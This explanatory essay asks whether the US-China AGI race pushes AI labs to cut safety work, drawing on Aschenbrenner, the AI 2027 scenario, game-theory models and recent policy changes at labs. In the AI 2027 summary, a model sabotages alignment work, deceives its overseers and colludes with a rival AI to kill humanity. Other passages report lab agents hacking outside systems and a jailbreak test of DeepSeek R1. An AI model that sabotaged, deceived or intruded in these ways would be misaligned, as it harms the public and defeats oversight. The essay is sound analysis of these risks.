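# The US-China AGI Race and the Claim That Competition Makes AI Labs Skip Safety

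## What does the race premise claim, and where does it come from?

The race premise is the claim that competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make AI developers cut safety work that they would otherwise do. AGI means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The developers that matter most here are the frontier labs, the companies building the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety work includes stopping terrorists from getting help with a bioweapon, but the argument is mostly about misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and which alignment research tries to prevent.

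Two texts are central to the premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, followed in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, with forecasts and technical notes attached. Kokotajlo, also a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that produced the scenario. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*.

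### The four claims

The argument behind the premise runs in four steps:

1. The US and China will both pursue AGI in earnest.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage, meaning a technological edge large enough to overpower every rival.
3. Safety work costs time.
4. So a front-runner with a small lead will skip it. (The lead is the time by which the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, usually given in months.)

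The second claim sounds the strangest, since a few months rarely decide anything between great powers. It depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. When this happens very fast, it is called an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure the speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a lab makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without AI help. In their scenario, the leading lab reaches a multiplier of about 50 by September 2027, or roughly a year of progress every week. Two months at that rate would equal more than eight years of ordinary research, although they also expect the lab to hit diminishing returns soon.

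Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to make the military part of the argument. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He argued that superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's lead did. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, he wrote, a lead of months might be sufficient. He thought even nuclear deterrence might fail, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles.

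A developer can put more into safety by delaying its next system or by moving computing power from capability research to alignment research. Either choice slows it down relative to a rival that does neither. The fourth claim is that the people in charge will fear losing the race more than they fear the system they are building. If every competitor reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its safety standards because the others do or might. Fear of what a rival might do is enough, so a lab can cut corners even when that rival is moving slowly or not racing at all.

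### Aschenbrenner: build a lead, then spend it

In 2024, Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as level with the second tier of American labs at best. He argued that China could catch up "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized AGI's importance, not that it was already racing. He gave three reasons. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100. Over the previous decade, China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the entire US has. And American labs guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or the finished model.

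He acknowledged that Beijing might mismanage the effort or overregulate it, and said he did not know the party's intentions. He still advised assuming an all-out Chinese programme. The first step of his argument depends on that planning assumption.

His main idea about safety is that a lead gives a country time to take precautions. He expected that making superhuman systems trustworthy might require a delay of, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. After that delay, a country that had a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, while a country that had a two-month lead would be four months behind.

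The subtraction is correct only if the rival keeps going at full speed throughout. If the rival stops for the same six months, the lead doesn't change, which is the basic case for a treaty. It is also correct only if all months matter equally, but Aschenbrenner argues that a few months during an intelligence explosion could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. Theft can also eliminate a lead overnight. Aschenbrenner put so much weight on securing the labs because a rival that had stolen a model, and was willing to take more risks with it, could get through its own intelligence explosion faster than the country that built the model.

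Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, because of the risk of breakout, in which one party to the treaty secretly races ahead. He contrasted AI with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the US and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Neither could gain much by cheating, because a few hundred extra bombs would not have let it escape retaliation. With AI, he argued, a country that cheated could gain total dominance from a lead of only months. He also thought that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear misalignment will want to have it first.

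He therefore proposed making the deal once it is clear that the US will win. The US would then offer China and other adversaries non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return they would accept limits on dangerous uses of the technology. He took the nuclear non-proliferation regime as his precedent.

The difficulty arises before that offer is made. Aschenbrenner himself expected that a country falling behind would have strong incentives to attack the leader's computing clusters while it still could. A longer lead therefore allows more time for safety work but also gives the rival more reason to strike. He hoped that a generous offer would prevent a last-ditch attack, but that requires Beijing to believe a promise of non-interference from a country that will soon be able to break it without consequences.

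### *AI 2027*: a vote with two months to spare

*AI 2027* describes a scenario of the kind Aschenbrenner most feared, a tight race. In mid-2026 the fictional Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, the fictional leading American company. China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits to AGI and begins to nationalise AI research. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By late summer DeepCent is two months behind.

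Then OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. Adding random noise to copies of the model improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the intact model had been quietly sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging deception and takeover. But such probes also give false alarms, and all the evidence is circumstantial. The team members want to shelve Agent-4 and go back to a weaker model until they know more.

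There are two obstacles to slowing down. One comes from China, where DeepCent is two months behind. The other is domestic, since the company leaders and senior defence officials who must decide would lose much of their own power by slowing down.

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and a joint committee of company and government representatives then makes the decision. The story splits into two branches at this point, and the committee's vote is 6–4 in both.

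In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to itself. In November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, afraid of both American power and misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leadership argues to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees. American and Chinese AI systems later make their own deal under cover of a sham peace agreement, and in 2030 the resulting system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This outcome depends on the misalignment being real and on nobody catching it after the fixes. It also depends on the US refusing the treaty, which fits badly with Aschenbrenner's picture, because the American lead has grown and the rival wants to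 stop, yet OpenBrain still uses none of its extra time for safety.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies of the model, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. OpenBrain then builds a more transparent replacement that reasons in readable English. The replacement speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December the United States has lost its lead.

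The US recovers by concentrating its computing power. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. Diplomats discuss a mutual slowdown without result. The good ending therefore depends on alignment research succeeding within a few months and on a large reserve of hardware to make up the lost time. Even then, in April 2028, some researchers beg for more time to check the first superintelligent model, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

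*AI 2027* presents all this as a prediction and says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Its timeline was at the fast end of what the team believed. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had moved to 2028 and other members of the team had later dates. A story like this can show how the four claims might fit together, but it is weak evidence that real executives would behave this way. The vote in the story could go 6–4 in either direction, which suggests that the team did not think the fourth claim was certain.

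### Where the two part

Both texts predict that a close race would destroy caution. Aschenbrenner concluded that the US must avoid a close race by getting far ahead. Kokotajlo and his colleagues instead wrote that slowing down was the better choice at their scenario's branch point, though they declined to endorse either branch as a roadmap. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, joined by Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead, published the plan they do endorse, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they call "a recommendation, not a prediction".

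In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the US and China, Axios reported. Several companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence, and AI companies would open everything except their model weights to outside scrutiny. Semafor described the proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research, but the proposal's wording is closer to pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

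The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both believe that a few months could be decisive. Aschenbrenner concludes that a treaty will fail because cheating would be irresistible, while the AI Futures Project concludes that a treaty is necessary because nobody in a close race has time to be careful. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether inspectors could detect a secret programme before it succeeded. In *AI 2027*, American officials observe that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. Talks stall in the slowdown ending mainly for political reasons. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the technical checks would guarantee the other's honesty. Kokotajlo does not claim to have solved this problem, but he told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience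 that would probably not listen.

Aschenbrenner's alternative is also demanding, because it requires a lead of about two years. In *AI 2027*, the American lead is down to about six months even before the theft.

Steven Veld's January 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, adds competition between American companies to the race with China. Veld thought that a single dominant American company no longer matched the facts, so he gave OpenBrain two domestic competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. DeepCent starts more than six months behind. The companies put capability first because any that slows down will lose to its domestic rivals. In Aschenbrenner's terms, a six-month safety delay would still leave OpenBrain about level with China, but five months behind the two American firms, so OpenBrain can't use the national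 lead to make time for safety. In both *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending and Veld's story, the President gets round this by merging the rivals' resources.

Veld's story also includes events that conflict with the fourth claim. After one of its models causes four deaths in a hospital, NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 4% to 9%. Later the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 despite the risk of losing to China, because a misaligned system would mean neither country had won. In his commentary, Veld still expects a narrow race among several companies to take resources away from alignment. But he gave that effect little weight in the plot because OpenBrain was already spending only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*.

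## Why would a race make developers less careful, and is it like an arms race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave a mathematical version of the claim that a front-runner with a small lead will skip safety work, two years before OpenAI was founded. It models a race to build the first powerful AI between teams that can stand for companies or countries.

### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

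Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

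The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The rival can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. If it does, its AI will be safe with a probability just under s − Δ, and since it values a safe win at 1, that is also what the move is worth. If it holds back, the leader wins and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e). So the rival will cut safety whenever

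s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. If it tries to be safer, the rival picks a lower level, the leader has to lower its own in response, and both keep cutting until the leader is back at Δ/e.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 lowers that chance to 60%. Halving enmity to 0.5 instead has the same effect, because 0.2/0.5 is also 0.4. Aschenbrenner's plan focuses mostly on increasing the lead and leaves reducing enmity until later.

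These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.2 represents. It is a head start that the rival could cancel by lowering its safety level by 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also drew capabilities at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means skill matters more relative to risk-taking. With a maximum of 1, full enmity and public capabilities, their formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Extra teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

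Information makes things worse too, which is more surprising. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum of 2, the average risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own. A leader that can't see a rival close behind has less reason to gamble. (AI companies publish benchmark scores and can test each other's released models, so they seem closer to the 42% case.)

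Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the earlier result about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. The model also shows that if one firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down as well, an effect that Aschenbrenner's arithmetic on delays leaves out.

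### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave like the teams in these models. The experiment matched 338 participants, recruited online, in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players couldn't plan for a known last move.

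A player who chose Safe earned 1 if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 if not. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the players split it if they tied. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

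The results did not support the hypotheses registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

The effects in the title come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 later decisions. Imitation was the clearest effect. If a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just played Unsafe. Race position had a weaker effect. When both players had just played Safe, each step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly reversed,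 with a larger lead associated with more Unsafe play. I would put much more weight on the imitation result than on the "falling behind" result.

The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and only the size of the risk varied. Two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones, so participants had a reason to choose Unsafe apart from beating a rival. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the race premise is about disasters that hit everybody. And the participants were individuals playing for small sums, who didn't have to consider regulators, safety staff or reputation as a lab does, or the military and voters as a state does. Labs' past conduct is better evidence of how they respond to competition.

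### Can racing be against a racer's own interest?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that, at full enmity, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A leader will therefore accept an 80% chance of disaster, because both outcomes are worth nothing to it. But if an unsafe AI would destroy the winner too, a state might much prefer that nobody built it.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, objected to the arms race comparison in Time in 2023. She argued that one side can win a classic arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he thinks another might. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she added that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward it. For example, several cities might race to haul wooden horses through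 their gates, but none of them could learn what was inside the horses from the fact that the others were racing.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage also has reason to fear losing control of it. A superintelligence that could overpower every army would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Such an advantage would also require capabilities to jump very quickly, which is when developers would have the least time to work out how to control them.

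Some researchers have concluded that the race is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt), not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses, and races only if it expects the other to race.

Which game the race resembles depends on how likely doom is and how bad it would be compared with the value of winning. Let p be the probability that a newly built superintelligence causes doom, W the value of winning and D the badness of doom, with a mutual pause worth 0. According to the August 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, building while the rival pauses is tempting only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means p must be below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad.

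Passing the threshold isn't enough for a pause, because each side still does better by building if it expects the other to build. If doom is still nine times as bad, and losing is as bad as winning is good, then at a 12% chance of doom a state should pause only if it is more than about 81% confident that its rival will. At a 20% chance of doom, it needs only about 44% confidence. So Katzke and Futerman are right that verification can be imperfect, but how imperfect it can be depends heavily on how dangerous both sides think the technology is.

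Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extended the 2013 model so that catastrophe could be worse than losing. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. On a scale where losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, their formulas imply that two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty will each stick to a mutual pause if they value catastrophe at about −1.6 or worse. To keep pausing while the other side races, a state would have to value catastrophe at about −8.9 or worse. They also found cases in which the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

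Staying out of the race also doesn't protect anyone from a shared risk. In their model of competing firms, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that, above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe will hit a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Katzke and Futerman accept a similar point about states. Suppose the US sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if the US doesn't. If the US considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. But a treaty that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

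The best reply to the self-defeating-race objection is that rivals may disagree about the danger, and one optimist is enough to make both build. Suppose both governments think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the probability of doom at 2% and the other at 30%. The first is below the 10% threshold, so it wants to build even if the other pauses. The second would honour a mutual pause, but it can see that the first won't, so it builds too.

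*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and lists differing perceptions as a limitation. Roussel and colleagues also left differing beliefs to future work. This is a serious gap, because people in power seem to disagree. The LessWrong post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it isn't zero. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Evidence could narrow these disagreements, but it would have to reach both governments in time and convince them.

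### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The AI race is like an arms race in some respects but not others. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a 2026 Lawfare article, law professors Arbel and Tokson rejected the idea of a race that one side can win.

The space race had a finish line, landing astronauts on the Moon, but military AI keeps accumulating capabilities with no fixed end. Nuclear weapons had no finish line either. The US built the first bomb in 1945, and its monopoly lasted just four years, as Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026). Aschenbrenner's argument requires a point after which the leader pulls away too fast for anyone to catch up, even if the race has no fixed end. Only an intelligence explosion would provide such a point.

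Arbel and Tokson agree that recursive self-improvement is the best case for a lasting lead. They doubt it would be enough, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would limit the leader's progress. A rival would then catch up soon after its own systems began improving themselves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility of an intelligence explosion more seriously, and think the use of AI coding agents to build new AI may be an early stage of one. The dispute is about how quickly AI systems would improve themselves, which game theory can't settle.

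Even a large lead might not be decisive. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked, so hacking couldn't easily disable them. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it is far from obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought deterrence might fail. Nobody has tested either view, and Arbel and Tokson concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous".

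A false belief in decisive advantage could do much of the same damage, because leaders who think a rival is about to make their deterrent useless have a reason to race or attack first.

AI knowledge spreads faster than nuclear technology did. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later. OpenAI had kept its methods quiet, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on factories and manufacturing know-how that are hard to copy. A lead in computing power depends on these more than a lead in algorithms does.

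Fast copying doesn't clearly make a race safer. In the 2013 model, it shrinks the lead (Δ), which makes the leader less careful. But if the runner-up can soon have the same technology, losing is also less terrible, which should reduce enmity (e). If both halve, Δ/e stays the same and the leader is no safer than before.

The two races are harder to compare on verification. Inspectors could count missiles and bombers, though American officials still got the numbers badly wrong during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors would only need to find a superintelligence project, not measure all AI. They say such a project would require enormous data centres that satellites can see, and should look different from civilian work.

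However, if commercial labs get there through their ordinary product releases, that difference mostly disappears. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make a project easier to hide. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break out, less stable. That model also treats racing as the only rational strategy even when the risk is existential, the opposite of Katzke and Futerman's conclusion.

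The arms race comparison is weakest on whether the weapon endangers its owner. A nuclear warhead can go off by accident, but it doesn't pursue aims of its own, and the main danger to its owner is retaliation for using it. The LessWrong post therefore treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and using them as a stag hunt. Building a misaligned superintelligence, however, could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

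The Manhattan Project did face one risk of this kind. Some of its physicists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, so they calculated the probability before the test and found it was small. Nobody can yet calculate the equivalent probability for superintelligence, and experts disagree widely about it.

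## Have AI companies cut safety work, and was China the reason?

Frontier labs have loosened some of their written safety promises since 2025, and Anthropic blamed competition for the biggest change. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned China when explaining its changes. Much less evidence exists about what the labs do in practice, and most of it comes from press reports.

### Changes to the written rules

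OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models that could cause severe harm. A model that reaches "High" capability in biology or hacking, for example, must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, added an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

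Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its standards but didn't itself relax any, and OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which should make any use of the clause visible. OpenAI didn't mention any country. A Chinese lab could trigger the clause, but so could xAI or Meta.

Anthropic made a stronger promise and then withdrew it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's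 chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It was changing its rules because of what rivals might do, which is enough for a race to the bottom. Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, policymakers had shifted their priorities to competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

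The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

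Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strict requirements, which it could relax if rivals were lax. It now starts from looser requirements and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund still thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

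An appendix on competitors comes very close to the race premise. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can contain catastrophic risk or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there are such competitors but all of them can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But the appendix applies to competitors in any country, and Anthropic's closest ones are American, so even a two-year lead over China would not oblige it to delay if OpenAI or Google were a month behind.

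Version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's commitment to protect against Chinese theft, which would be odd if fear of China were behind these changes. It moved RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights, out of Anthropic's own commitments and into its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had already narrowed its security standard in May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state from the threats it had to stop. Anthropic argued then that its models weren't yet dangerous enough to need that protection, and did not mention competition.

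### Changes in practice

In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, a model from 2023. OpenAI wrote that month that it was improving models more often and had built automated tests to keep up, alongside slower expert reviews. A shorter review isn't necessarily worse, but its length doesn't show whether the automated tests are as thorough.

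Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and didn't publish the safety documentation until weeks later. People were using the model before outsiders could read how Google had tested it, but the delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests.

A more serious report came in September 2026, when the New York Times wrote that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the report but did not connect the executives' decision to China.

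### Whose competition?

For an American lab, the nearest rivals are other American labs. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described Anthropic and OpenAI as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He thought the same was true of Google and xAI. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell in the week after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

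Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because of competitors, the closest of which are American. Shorter reviews at OpenAI and late documentation at Google look like the result of ordinary pressure to release products, though there is little direct evidence of motive. Of these changes, OpenAI's clause on rivals is the most likely to have been caused by China, because Chinese labs publish much less safety testing than American ones.

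The companies' public arguments don't settle whether China was the reason for any cuts to safety work. Lawfare quotes the leader of a tech trade group calling a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation "important in the race against China", and advertisements for the ban used the same argument. A company has a reason to talk to politicians about China whether or not China affects its schedule, because national security is a better argument against regulation than profit is.

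Release dates don't show whether China was the reason either. If OpenAI hurries a model out to beat Google, it also helps keep the US ahead of China, so either motive could explain the same date. If the Chinese labs disappeared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing for the same customers, investors and researchers, so most of the pressure would probably remain.

China may have a larger effect through politics. Lobbyists cite it to defeat regulation, and weak regulation is one of the reasons Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment. Rivalry with China could therefore reduce safety work even at a lab that ignores Chinese competitors. The size of this effect depends on what rules Congress would otherwise have passed, which nobody knows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the lobbyists' argument in a company statement defending SB 53, a California law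 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.

Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 paper on competition with China, predicts that if Chinese labs were level with US labs or close behind, firms in both countries would probably feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might hesitate to regulate. This prediction is about a closer race than today's, so it isn't an admission about Anthropic's own conduct. The paper also argues for tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

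### Safety testing at Chinese labs

The same paper collects evidence that leading Chinese labs do less safety work. As of 2025, only three of 13 had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. In April 2026, an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was far less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction. Chinese labs also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone who downloads them remove the safeguards.

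These findings are about disclosure and misuse. A lab may run tests that it doesn't publish, and a model that refuses every malicious request could still be misaligned. The findings also don't show that racing the US caused the gap, since Chinese labs might have tested just as little without a race. But poor safeguards in China could affect American labs, because OpenAI's clause on rivals covers a dangerous Chinese model with few protections.

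### Labs that slowed down anyway

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). In September, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

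Both decisions are some evidence against the race premise, under which a company that has fallen behind should take more risks, not hold back a model. OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time, and Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "beating OpenAI at its own game". But the delays were short, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Both decisions also came after a very public failure, so they are better evidence that an incident can slow a lab down than that a lab will slow down before one happens.

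### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 12 September, Amodei (2026) echoed their wording in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks worse, and that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack made him worry that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

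His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

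According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought getting rival powers to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

Amodei blamed commerce for the race to the bottom, but he gave China as the reason not to slow down too much. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have. If they slowed down by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

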